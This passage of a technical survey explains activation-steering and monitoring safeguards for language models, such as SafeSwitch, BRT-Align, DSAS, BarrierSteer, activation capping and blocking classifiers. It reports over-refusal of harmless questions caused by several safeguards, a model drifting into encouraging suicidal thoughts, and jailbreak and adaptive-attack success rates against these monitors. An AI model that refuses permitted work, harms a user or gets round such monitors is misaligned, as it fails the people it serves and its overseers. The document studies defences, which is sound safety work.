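They began by plotting Llama 3.1 8B's activations for three groups of prompts: harmless ones, harmful ones that the model refused and harmful ones that it answered. In the deeper layers, the boundary between harmless and harmful prompts was almost at right angles to the boundary between refusing and complying. This suggests that recognising a harmful request and deciding to refuse it are largely separate processes, and the monitor has a separate part for each. One small neural network estimates the probability that the instruction is harmful. Another estimates the probability that the model will comply. SafeSwitch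 multiplies them:

p(harmful answer) = p(harmful instruction) × p(compliance)

and switches to its fallback if the product exceeds 0.5. Suppose an instruction is harmful with probability 0.9. If the model will comply with probability 0.2, the product is 0.18 and nothing happens, because the model will probably refuse by itself. At a compliance probability of 0.8, the product is 0.72 and the gate opens.

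SafeSwitch uses one network to detect harmful instructions and another to predict whether the model will comply. An instruction's harmfulness depends only on the prompt, and the harmfulness network became less accurate as the model wrote more. The compliance network became more accurate once it could read activations from the start of the answer. SafeSwitch therefore waits until the model has generated three tokens before it determines whether to intervene. Waiting for more tokens improved the compliance prediction only slightly.

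As its fallback, SafeSwitch replaces the output layer, the matrix that turns the last activation into a probability for each token, instead of adding a steering vector. The new layer is a copy that the researchers fine-tuned on refusals written by GPT-4, and it has less than 6% as many parameters as the model. Unlike steering, the replacement leaves no altered keys and values in the cache, because it comes after all the other layers, but the tokens already written still influence what follows.

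Han and colleagues report that SafeSwitch cuts harmful outputs by about 80%. Across the four models they tested, the share of harmful requests answered fell by 85% to 91% on Sorry-Bench and by 61% to 74% on TrustLLM, another safety benchmark. The results for two of the models show what the gate adds compared with leaving the refusal layer on all the time:

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, original | Llama, refusal layer always on | Llama, SafeSwitch | Ministral 8B, original | Ministral, refusal layer always on | Ministral, SafeSwitch |
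| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests answered, Sorry-Bench | 58.1% | 2.3% | 6.6% | 80.9% | 0.8% | 7.6% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 73.5% | 36.5% | 62.5% | 79.0% | 2.0% | 55.5% |
| AlpacaEval score | 32.6 | 17.2 | 30.6 | 37.7 | 3.6 | 32.2 |
| Trivia questions, TriviaQA | 68.1 | 66.9 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 25.1 | 58.4 |

The trivia scores barely moved for any of the four models, presumably because the monitor almost never fired on those questions. On XSTest, however, the share of harmless questions answered fell by 9 to 23.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Ministral went from refusing about one in five of these questions to almost half. Han and colleagues suspect this over-refusal occurs because their monitor reads the activation of only one token.

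The reduction in the table also depends on the researchers having trained the refusal layer on requests from the same two safety benchmarks they used to test it. When they trained it on TrustLLM alone, Llama still answered 29.6% of the harmful Sorry-Bench requests, which is about half the original rate but more than four times the 6.6% in the table. A layer trained only on Sorry-Bench let through 8.9% of TrustLLM's requests, slightly more than the 7.6% after training on both.

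Users may find SafeSwitch's refusals more helpful than the original ones. With SafeSwitch, 70% of Llama's refusals included a reason or a constructive suggestion, up from 33%. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers towards both refusal and a constructive alternative, coordinating the two as the model writes.

### BRT-Align: a forecast at every token

BRT-Align, Karnik and Bansal's method, is the most direct application of runtime assurance to language models. BRT stands for backward reachable tube, the control-engineering term for the set of states from which a system will fail whatever its controller does. The system can still recover from any state outside the tube.

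To apply this idea, Karnik and Bansal treat an answer as a trajectory through activation space, in which each new token moves the model's layer 20 activation to a new point, z. The full state of the process is the key-value cache, but the cache grows with every token, so they keep only the newest token's activation. This is an approximation, because two conversations with different caches can pass through nearly the same z and continue differently. They also assume that the model always picks the most likely next token, so that there is only one possible continuation, but most chat services choose tokens partly at random.

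The next ingredient is a safety score. A classifier trained on about 58 million tweets reads the text so far and estimates the probability that it is offensive. The safety score ℓ is 0.5 minus that probability, so a score of zero or less counts as failure. The value V(z) is the worst safety score from the current token to the end of the answer:

V(z_t) = the minimum of ℓ(z_t), ℓ(z_t+1), …, ℓ(z_T)

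Here is an invented answer of five tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that the text so far is offensive | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Safety score ℓ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Value V | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

A filter that checked only ℓ would trigger at token 4, after the offensive text had already appeared, whereas V is negative from the first token.

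The future scores aren't known while the model is writing, so Karnik and Bansal train a neural network to estimate V from z alone. Each model completes prompts from BeaverTails, a large safety dataset, and the researchers score the text after every token. They then compute V backwards from the last token, whose V is its own safety score. For each earlier token, V is the smaller of its own score and the next token's V, apart from a small correction that helps training. A version that needs less compute labels every token with the final score, but it tends to give its warning later.

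The filter then works as follows, with an edit u that it adds to z before the model continues:

- If V(z) > α, then u = 0.
- If V(z) ≤ α, then u is the edit of length at most R that makes V(z + u) as large as possible.

The threshold α is a safety margin, set between 0 and 0.3 in the experiments. The filter tries random candidate edits within the distance R and keeps the one with the highest estimated value. CAST adds the same refusal vector to every flagged prompt, whereas BRT-Align chooses a new direction at each token that needs one. BRT-Align stops editing once V rises above α and starts again if V falls back below it.

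Karnik and Bansal describe these edits as small, but the permitted distance, R, was sometimes large. They chose R separately for each model by testing several values. For Qwen2 1.5B, R was 100, while the longest activation measured at that layer had a length of 80. For Falcon 7B, the figures were 120 and 117.5. In these two models, an edit could be larger than the activation it changed. For Llama 2 7B, R was only 4% of the maximum length.

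A more basic difference from Simplex is that a low value from the network doesn't certify that steering can still keep the answer safe. In the full theory, V is the worst future score under the *best possible* sequence of edits, so a positive V means that some sequence of edits will keep the answer safe. Karnik and Bansal give this definition but train their network on unedited answers. The network therefore estimates what the unsteered model will do, and a low value predicts danger if the model isn't steered.

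The vehicle described earlier travels at 20 m/s and needs 40 m to stop. If its driver is asleep, a monitor that forecasts what the driver will do predicts a crash at both 60 m and 30 m from the wall, although braking can prevent the crash at 60 m but not at 30 m. Auto GCAS avoids this problem by predicting the path with a recovery, whereas BRT-Align predicts the path without one.

The search for an edit partly makes up for this, since V(z + u) estimates how the answer would turn out if the model continued from the edited activation. A clearly positive value is good evidence that the edit worked only if the estimate is accurate. It may be inaccurate because the network was trained on natural activations, and z + u may be unlike any of them. Picking the candidate with the highest estimate also favours candidates whose estimates are too high. In the tests, the main version of BRT-Align removed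 the offensive content from 54% to 85% of the answers that would otherwise have contained it, depending on the model.

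## The case for steering in proportion to risk

A gate reduces the monitor's score to a yes or a no. With a threshold of 0.5, a prompt that scores 0.51 receives the whole steering vector and one that scores 0.49 receives none of it. A false alarm therefore damages a harmless answer as much as steering can, and a missed prompt gets no protection. Graded steering sets the strength from the score itself, so a mistake near the threshold leads to a partial correction instead of a full one or none.

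A partial correction also protects only partly. Whether grading beats a gate depends on how the benefit and the damage grow with the strength. Let s be the strength, from 0 (off) to 1 (full), and p the probability that the context is risky. Suppose that steering brings a benefit of s if the context is risky and does damage of s if it is harmless. The expected gain is

p × s − (1 − p) × s = (2p − 1) × s

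This is largest at full strength if p is above 0.5 and at zero strength if p is below it, so the best rule is a gate. But damage may grow faster than that. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that for small α the added error on ordinary text grows with the square of the strength. The expected gain is then

p × s − (1 − p) × s²

and the best strength is p / (2(1 − p)), capped at 1. That comes to 0.06 at p = 0.1, 0.21 at p = 0.3 and 0.5 at p = 0.5, and steering should be fully on once p reaches two thirds. Grading gains most in the middle of this range. If nearly all of a monitor's scores are close to 0 or 1, there is little left to improve.

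The benefit may not grow smoothly with steering strength either. A model may keep complying until the push towards refusal is strong enough and then refuse outright, so steering at half strength would have side effects but no benefit. Toxic language can decrease by degrees, which makes it an easier test for graded methods than refusal. Simple forms of graded steering also change every answer slightly, because a risk score is almost never exactly zero, whereas a closed gate leaves the answer unchanged.

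### Scaling the vector by the monitor's score

*Steering Away from Harm* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2024) introduced an early graded method for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The method pushes each new token's activation away from a harmful direction, with a strength that depends on how closely the activation points that way. If the activation points the other way, the strength is zero. CAST's similarity test can't distinguish between activations that point toward a direction and those that point away from it.

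The method first has to subtract an average activation, because real activations cluster far from the origin and therefore point in similar directions. For example, (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.995. Subtracting their mean, (10.5, 10.5), makes them point in exactly opposite directions. On MiniGPT-4, the method cut the success rate of adversarial images from 45–54% to 9–15%, depending on how much the attacker could alter the image.

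*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, or DSAS, which researchers at Apple and the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona released in December 2025 and revised in July 2026, can turn almost any steering method into a graded one. At each layer, a small classifier gives every token a score between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + c)))

Here w is a list of learned weights and c is a learned constant. The score then mixes the original activation h with the steered one, T(h):

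h' = (1 − s)h + s·T(h)

If T(h) is the usual h + αv, this simplifies to h' = h + sαv, so the score multiplies the steering strength.

The monitor from the first section has weights (2, −1) and a threshold of 4, so c = −4. Both harmful requests score 2 above the threshold and get s = 0.88. The harmless requests score 2 and 4 below it and get s = 0.12 and 0.02. A gate would work better here because the monitor makes no mistakes, so the harmful requests would get the full vector and the harmless ones would get none. Graded steering can only do better than a gate when the monitor makes mistakes.

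DSAS needs very little data. The toxicity experiment used 32 toxic sentences as the source, 32 non-toxic sentences as the target and another 32 non-toxic sentences as a control. The source and target sets determine the steering vector, and the source and control sets train the score. The separate control set matters when the target is narrow. If the target were a list of refusals, a score trained with refusals as its only examples of safe text might flag a question about cats for correction.

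Nobody had labelled the tokens, so the researchers trained the score on each sentence's average activation and then applied it token by token. In one test, they checked the scores against online comments in which people had marked the toxic words. In toxic comments, a toxic token scored higher than a non-toxic one 70% to 76% of the time, depending on the model. This is well above chance, but many harmless tokens still get more steering than toxic ones.

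The classifiers were right about 76% to 80% of whole comments. If used as a gate, they would have misjudged more than a fifth of the comments on most of the models. Their scores were well calibrated, however. Among comments with a score near 0.7, about 70% were toxic, and the typical gap between the score and the actual rate was 2.5 to 4.9 percentage points.

That result comes from a test set in which half the comments were toxic. If only 2% were toxic, a comment scoring 0.5 would have about a 2% chance of being toxic, and one scoring 0.9 about a 16% chance. DSAS would still apply the vector at half strength to the first and nine tenths strength to the second. Steering in proportion to the score therefore doesn't remove the problem that rare risks pose for every monitor, although an operator could adjust the scores to account for how rare the risk is.

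DSAS also fails differently from a gate. When the researchers added heavy noise to the training activations, the scores settled around 0.5 and DSAS became uniform steering at half strength. They regard this as a safe failure because raising α restores ordinary uniform steering. Half-strength steering keeps some protection in place, but it also applies to every harmless answer and can make those answers worse.

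### Building the score into the edit

AlphaSteer doesn't use a separate monitor. It learns a matrix M and replaces each activation h with h + αMh. According to *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, M should map harmful activations to a refusal vector and leave harmless ones unchanged. Harmless activations stay unchanged because M responds only to directions they don't use, which form their null space.

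In two dimensions, suppose the harmless examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), which lie on one line through the origin. The direction (2, −1) is at right angles to that line, so its product with either example is zero. Its product with each of the harmful requests, (3, 0) and (5, 4), is 6. With the refusal vector (3, 1), the edit can therefore be

Mh = ((2h₁ − h₂) / 6) × (3, 1)

where h₁ and h₂ are the two numbers in h. Both harmful requests get the full refusal vector and both harmless examples get nothing. An activation of (3, 3) would get half.

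The other harmless request from the first section, (0, −2), is not on the line, and it gets a third of the refusal vector. Adding it to the harmless examples wouldn't help, because the examples would then cover both dimensions of the plane, and the only matrix that sends them all to zero is one that never steers. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room for directions that harmless examples don't use. But varied harmless text may use nearly all of them at least slightly, so in practice the edit to harmless text is only close to zero.

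AlphaSteer's edit, Mh, doubles when the activation h doubles, so it has no upper limit, unlike the DSAS score, which can't exceed 1. For activations of 4,096 numbers, the matrix M has almost 17 million entries, while DSAS learns 4,097 numbers per layer. The DSAS paper argues that the size of M makes AlphaSteer prone to fitting noise when there are few training examples.

Two other graded methods appear in the comparisons. MERA makes the smallest edit that brings a linear classifier's estimate of the risk down to a chosen limit, and makes no edit if the estimate is already below it. AdaSteer sets its strength from an activation's position along two directions, one for refusal and one for harmfulness, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*

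### A comparison at a fixed capability budget

Any steering method can reduce toxicity further by damaging the model more, so comparing methods at arbitrary strengths is not very informative. The DSAS researchers therefore allowed perplexity on Wikipedia, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to rise by at most 5% and MMLU accuracy to fall by at most 3%. They tried each method at many strengths and reported the lowest toxicity it reached within these limits. They measured toxicity by having a classifier rate the models' answers to prompts designed to provoke toxic language.

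| Toxicity of answers | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Uniform steering | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| MERA | 13.2% | 4.6% | 15.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% | 6.9% | 16.3% |
| DSAS with the uniform vector | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

DSAS has the lowest toxicity on all three models. It does better than uniform steering because it barely edits Wikipedia text, so it can use a larger α on toxic text before the damage reaches the limit. The researchers estimate that Gemma 2 2B needs about 2.8 times the normal strength under DSAS, since clearly toxic tokens lie further from harmless ones than average toxic sentences do.

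The advantage over CAST is less certain. On Qwen 2.5 7B, CAST's 11.1% was better than the 12.8% and 13.8% that DSAS reached when scaling two other steering methods. CAST also left that model's MMLU accuracy almost unchanged, at 74.3% compared with 74.2% without steering, while the best DSAS version lowered it to 73.0%. Graded steering doesn't always improve on uniform steering either. AlphaSteer and MERA, which are both graded, each did worse than uniform steering on two of the three models.

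According to the paper's appendix, CAST did poorly on Gemma 2 2B because its gate was so strict that it rarely steered. A larger α can't help when the gate stays closed. Consistent with this, Gemma's perplexity only went from 14.81 to 14.83 and its MMLU accuracy from 53.08% to 53.07%, so CAST had used almost none of its budget.

It is less clear why the gate was so strict. The search that chose its layer and threshold gave an F1 score of 72.8%, about the same as for the two Qwen models. A gate with that score must catch at least 57% of the toxic examples, even if it raises no false alarms. The gate must therefore have fired often on the data used to choose it, and the threshold probably did not carry over to the test prompts. A graded score is less prone to this kind of failure because it has no single cut-off. If every score dropped by 0.2, DSAS would steer less, while a gate might stop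 firing.

### Is it the grading that helps?

DSAS has a softer response than CAST and also makes steering decisions more often. CAST makes one per answer, while DSAS makes one at every token and every layer it steers. In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues removed much of this difference by running both methods as token-level gates at a single layer in each of two other models, under a similar budget. The tasks were to reduce toxic continuations and to stop the model from writing about a concept, such as churches or balloons.

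Neither method was consistently better. DSAS was ahead on toxicity in Gemma 3 4B and on concept removal in Qwen3 1.7B, and CAST was ahead in the other two cases. This suggests that much of DSAS's lead in its own comparison came from checking every token, which a gate can also do.

GAPS, the researchers' own method, individually selects which numbers in an activation (the paper calls them neurons) to change. CAST and DSAS both add the whole steering vector, or a fraction of it, to all the numbers. GAPS can run on top of either one.

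GAPS makes its first check in advance, comparing each neuron's values on undesired and desired text. It keeps the neuron only if one kind of text reliably produces higher values. With 700 examples of each, the undesired example must have the higher value in more than about 61% of random pairings with desired examples, or in fewer than 39%.

The second check happens at every token. GAPS models each neuron's values with two Gaussians, one for undesired text and one for desired text, and steers the neuron only if its current value is more likely under the undesired one. Suppose a neuron averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. At a value of 1.5, Bayes' rule gives a 73% probability that the value came from the toxic distribution, so GAPS changes it. At 0.4 the probability is 23%, so GAPS leaves it alone. Changing a value that already looks ordinary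 would only move the activation away from those the model normally produces.

These probabilities assume that toxic and ordinary text are equally common. If 2% of text were toxic, the cut-off in the example would rise from 1 to about 2.9. The researchers suggest this kind of adjustment but did not test it.

Each neuron's switch is either on or off, but an activation contains thousands of neurons, so together the switches vary the size and direction of the edit in fine steps. The table gives the lowest scores within the budget. For concept removal, scores are percentages of the unsteered model's rate of mentioning the concept.

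| Task and model | Unsteered | CAST | CAST with GAPS | DSAS | DSAS with GAPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity, Gemma 3 4B | 6.5% | 3.7% | 2.1% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Toxicity, Qwen3 1.7B | 6.4% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| Concept removal, Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 64.7% | 49.5% | 68.0% | 53.1% |
| Concept removal, Qwen3 1.7B | 100% | 66.8% | 61.4% | 66.4% | 59.2% |

Choosing neurons mattered more than choosing between a hard and a soft score. Most of the gain came from the second check, which on its own beat the first in seven of the eight combinations of task, model and method. The 0.5% figure is the most favourable result among the many strengths tried, so it may partly reflect luck, but GAPS improved all eight results.

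*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* tests graded strength more directly with its method, CAM-Steer. CAM-Steer steers by rotating the activation of the prompt's last token, and it computes a separate risk score for each of seven kinds of harm, such as self-harm and financial crime. Each score depends on how much more similar the activation is to typical unsafe prompts than to typical safe ones. The score is zero until this difference exceeds the 95th percentile for safe prompts, then rises linearly to 1 at the median for unsafe prompts.

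With this design, graded steering leaves most ordinary inputs unedited, which addresses the objection that it edits everything. Across six ordinary benchmarks, CAM-Steer edited none of the inputs to Qwen3 8B, 4% of those to Llama 3.1 8B and 16% of those to Gemma 2 9B. The mistaken edits on Gemma were mostly weak, and its benchmark scores stayed about the same.

Wang and colleagues then replaced CAM-Steer's variable angle with a fixed one, applied in full whenever any score was above zero. The share of harmful requests that got a safe response fell from 93.8% to 89.0% on Qwen, from 92.7% to 88.1% on Llama and from 97.5% to 96.5% on Gemma. Because the detector and the directions stayed the same, this test isolates the effect of varying the angle better than a comparison of whole methods. However, they set the fixed angle to the median of those CAM-Steer had used and did not tune it, so a larger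 fixed angle might have recovered some of the loss.

In the same experiments on Llama, uniform steering produced safe responses to 87.1% of harmful requests, more than the conditional methods AdaSteer (79.4%), AlphaSteer (77.1%) and CAST (69.1%). CAST did worse than the unsteered model, which responded safely to 72.4%. The tuning favoured uniform steering, because the researchers chose the settings that produced the most safe responses and set no limit on the damage steering could do. Uniform steering did worse on the harmless questions in XSTest, where it scored 85.0% and CAM-Steer scored 96.0%.

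### BarrierSteer: a learned boundary

BarrierSteer sets the size of its edit with a rule from control engineering. For the car in the second section, engineers could derive the barrier function b from the laws of motion, and the filter required ḃ ≥ −βb. Nobody can write such a function for harmful text, so in *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) train neural networks to serve as the barrier function.

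They collected answers to 320 harmful requests under nine kinds of attack and had a classifier label each answer safe or unsafe. They then gave every token's activation at layer 20 the label of the whole answer, so even the harmless opening words of a harmful answer count as unsafe. This produced about 2.75 million labelled activations per model. They trained four small networks on these labels. All four should give a positive value for a safe activation, and at least one should give a negative value for an unsafe one. A formula combines the four values into a single barrier B, which is never higher than the lowest of them, so if B is positive, all four networks classify the activation as safe.

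When B is negative, BarrierSteer solves a small optimisation problem before the model continues. Let h_t be the activation the model has just computed and h_(t−1) the previous token's activation. The model's own movement is h_t − h_(t−1). BarrierSteer looks for the movement u that is closest to this one and satisfies the barrier condition:

minimise |u − (h_t − h_(t−1))|² subject to ∇B·u + βB ≥ 0

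where ∇B is the direction in which B increases fastest. The steered activation is h_(t−1) + u. With a single merged barrier, the solution is a short formula, and on Qwen2 1.5B the whole correction takes 2.4 milliseconds per steered token.

The two-dimensional monitor can serve as a barrier if B is 4 minus its score. Suppose the previous activation was (3, 1), with B = −1, and the model moves to (3, 0), with B = −2. The gradient ∇B is (−2, 1), so the model's movement, (0, −1), lowers B by 1. At β = 0.1, the condition requires the movement to raise B by at least 0.2. The smallest change that does this steers the activation to (2.52, 0.24), where B = −0.8. At β = 1, the result is (1.8, 0.6), where B = 1.

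Most of the correction at β = 0.1 cancels the activation's movement away from safety. The rest is a small push towards safety, which still leaves the activation on the unsafe side. The size of the correction depends more on which way the activation is moving than on how far it is past the boundary. If the activation had made the same move but ended only just past the boundary, the correction would still have been about five sixths as large. There would have been no correction if the activation had been moving back towards safety fast enough.

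BarrierSteer is less gradual than the barrier function for the car, which starts slowing the car while it is still safe. BarrierSteer does nothing while B is positive, so it combines a gate for when to steer with a graded rule for how much. This also reverses the effect of β. A larger β delays the intervention for the car, but it strengthens the push in BarrierSteer because the activation is already outside the safe set when steering begins.

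Under the paper's theorem, the update keeps an activation inside the learned safe set if it is already there. If the activation is outside, each step shrinks the shortfall, which is how far B is below zero, to at most e^(−β) times its previous value. At β = 0.1, that is a reduction of at least about 10% per step. Both results assume that B is smooth and that the difference between two successive activations approximates the model's movement over one step well. The proof treats the edit as a small continuous movement, but the actual edit is a single jump from the previous token's activation.

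Tran and colleagues state that this is not a worst-case guarantee. A single step may not reach the safe set. More importantly, the theorem concerns the learned set, and networks trained on a finite number of answers can't identify every activation that leads to harmful text. Even when the networks correctly classify an activation as safe, it passes through more layers, and the model may still choose a harmful token. The theorem therefore shows that the edit changes the score as intended, but it does not supply the model of the dynamics that was missing from the comparison with Simplex, because BarrierSteer never predicts what the language model will do next.

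BarrierSteer performed well against known attacks. It cut the average attack success rate on four models from between 6% and 51% to 1.3% or less, in tests that used the same nine kinds of attack but 80 new harmful requests. Attacks designed to adapt to the defence succeeded much more often on three of the four models. The graded edit seems to matter, since far more attacks succeeded against Gemma 2 9B when the researchers used the same barrier only to switch a fixed edit on and off.

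The steering strength, β, still needs careful tuning. Tran and colleagues give β = 0.01 for their main results, but the results for three of the four models match those for β = 0.1 in their fuller figures. This difference matters because damage can rise suddenly as β increases. On Ministral 8B, doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 raised the average refusal rate on harmless XSTest questions from 21% to 68% and cut the GSM8K score from 63% to 10%, with large variation between training runs.

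## The case against a steering switch: steer always, or stop the output

A steering switch has two parts, a monitor and an edit to the model's activations, and critics of the switch would drop one or the other. Some would steer every answer, which needs no monitor. Others would keep the monitor but stop a flagged answer or hand it to someone else instead of steering it.

### Steering every answer

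Steering that is always on can't fail to activate or activate too late. In the CAST tests, most models refused more harmful prompts when the refusal vector was always on than when it was applied conditionally.

Constant steering is also easier to test. Adding the same vector to every token at one layer only adds a constant to that layer, so the result is a slightly different model, and its test results apply to what users get. A gated system has a steered mode, an unsteered mode and a rule for switching between them. If the gate fires on 0.1% of ordinary requests, a test with 1,000 of them will trigger the steered mode about once.

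Another argument is that developers train monitors on examples of risky input, but a fault a model picked up in training may appear in conversations nobody would label dangerous. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had other language models play the user in conversations with three open models. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains. In coding and writing, the models stayed close to their usual helpful persona, which the researchers call the Assistant. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI, although nobody was attempting a jailbreak. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts.

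This only partly supports steering always. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how far the model was from the Assistant, so a monitor could learn to recognise conversations where that distance is large. But it would have to flag emotional disclosures and questions about a model's inner life, most of which are harmless. Misalignment that leaves no trace in the input would be a stronger reason to steer always, but the experiment did not test for it.

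Constant steering towards the Assistant reduces harm. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, gave Qwen3 32B harmful requests in nine languages, with a jailbreak instruction to play a harmful character. The model gave clear and useful help with 51.1% of the requests without steering and 22.9% with steering.

The main objection to steering always is that the edit must be mild enough for every task the model performs. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that damage grows with the square of the steering strength α when α is small, which gives a rough idea of how much this limits the strength. If an operator accepts a fixed average amount of damage to harmless answers, a gate that fires on 5% of them can steer √20, or about 4.5, times as strongly as an always-on edit. This comparison somewhat overstates the gate's advantage, because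 damage may grow differently at larger strengths and each wrongly flagged answer is damaged 20 times as much.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues' own remedy for drift, activation capping, runs at every token but changes only activations outside a normal range. To find that range, they had each model answer the same 240 questions as itself and as 275 characters, such as a jester or a ghost. The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over the characters that the model fully played. Capping sets a floor, τ, on how far an activation extends along this axis:

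h' = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, rescaled to length 1. Take v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 3. The activation (3, 4) extends 5 along v, so it stays as it is. The activation (1, 2) extends only 2.2. Capping adds the missing 0.8 along v, which gives (1.48, 2.64). An activation just below the floor gets a tiny correction, so capping has no sudden jump at its threshold, unlike CAST.

Lu and colleagues call this a form of conditional steering, but it also has the main advantage of constant steering, because no separate monitor has to trigger it. The floor itself serves as the monitor, and it can detect movement along only one direction. A model playing a demon gave more harmful answers than one playing an angel, although both were about equally far from the Assistant.

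The best settings capped 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80. They cut harmful answers to 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks covering instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose these settings from many candidates using the same tests, so the result is probably somewhat optimistic. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded at least 65% of the time, so more than a quarter would still succeed after the cut.

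The floor was the 25th percentile of the projections in their data, which is roughly the default Assistant's own average, so capping presumably nudges many ordinary activations too. Yoo and colleagues compared Qwen3 32B's default state in 31 languages with a floor set from English data, and only the English state was above it. In the other 30 languages, capping would push even the model's average ordinary state, generally furthest in languages with little text on the web. For those users, capping would come close to constant steering. This calculation uses average activations, so it does not show whether the answers would get worse.

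### Stopping the output

If a monitor is accurate enough to trigger steering, it is accurate enough to trigger a block, a refusal or human review. After a correct detection, a block always prevents the rest of the answer, but steering may not. In the CAST tests, Danube still gave some harmful answers when steered.

When the monitor raises a false alarm, steering with a refusal vector is no gentler than stopping the output, because the user gets a refusal either way. Steering has an advantage only if the steered answer is still useful. Lu and colleagues found that models steered towards the Assistant usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. When asked for ways to disrupt businesses that damage the environment, Llama suggested boycotts instead of vandalism.

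Anthropic built its production safeguards around blocking. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that watches Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear monitor reads the model's activations while it writes and averages its score over recent tokens, so a single odd token can't stop an answer. A high score brings in a second classifier, a smaller Claude model fine-tuned to judge the answer together with the user's messages. The system then combines the two:

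final score = 0.55 × monitor score + 0.45 × classifier score

The system refuses if the final score exceeds the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0, the monitor's score is 2 and the classifier's is −4. The final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so the answer continues.

Anthropic ran the system in the background on a month of real traffic. The activation monitor passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% more computation.

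A steering switch could use the same two-stage check, but steering has less benefit over blocking as false alarms become rarer. With 5 refusals in 10,000 exchanges, steering instead of blocking would spare very few users a refusal, and it would let a dangerous answer through whenever it failed.

An operator can also hand a flagged request to a weaker model. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. When classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic considers this far better for users than an outright refusal. Developers can also test the fallback separately before they rely on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, and Mythos 5, the same model as Fable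 5 with fewer safeguards, scored 88.0%. Fable 5 switched to Opus in 20.9% of the trials and scored 84.3%.

Anthropic first chose something closer to a steering switch for requests about developing frontier language models. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the original policy, under which safeguards would limit the model's effectiveness on about 0.03% of traffic without telling the user, through methods such as altered prompts, steering vectors or light fine-tuning. The policy did not specify which of these methods Anthropic used. According to Anthropic, early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, but the launched version did not increase signs of distress. Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguards with a visible switch to Opus 4.8 within days, after researchers protested.

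The protests were about secrecy and restrictions on AI research, so they are not evidence that steering failed. But they do point to a practical difference. A block is obvious, while a steered answer may look like an ordinary answer of lower quality. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that users can't report false alarms they can't see, so the developer loses information that would help improve the monitor. It also gives the best argument for hiding the intervention, that attackers who see a block know immediately that their attempt has failed. An operator could steer openly, but would then give up that advantage.

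### When stopping is unsafe

Blocking an output has a known result only if nothing bad happens while the system is stopped. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, give the example of an AI agent that refuses to steer a car that is approaching an obstacle at high speed. They argue that such agents need a fallback that corrects the action.

Their system, ReGuard, is a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that serves as both monitor and fallback. It reads a text description of the situation and the agent's proposed action. It neither reads nor changes the agent's activations, so the same copy can supervise different models. The safety margin, ℓ, is a quantity such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. For each proposed action, ReGuard estimates the lowest value ℓ would reach if the best possible recovery followed. BRT-Align instead forecasts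 what happens when nobody intervenes. If ReGuard's estimate is positive, it lets the action through; otherwise, it substitutes an action of its own. It learns by trial and error in a simulator, where ℓ comes from actual outcomes, such as collisions, instead of a judgement about text.

In the main test, a simulated car had to get past obstacles by steering left, right or straight ahead. Here each system drove the whole way:

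| Driver | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controller with access to the true positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on an AI judge's ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard was better at driving than at monitoring. It flagged only 56% of the actions it then failed to recover from, because it overestimated its ability to recover. Its false alarm rate was about 1%.

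Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a switch over three other Llama models and compared it with a monitor that stopped the car. Stopping had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended before the crash; a real car at speed can't stop instantly. Stopping also got no more cars to the goal than leaving the models unsupervised. Adding a separately trained recovery driver to this monitor barely helped, because the monitor checked only whether the next action would cause a crash and often fired too late. Steering methods such as CAST may have the same problem, because their designers also build the detector and the edit separately.

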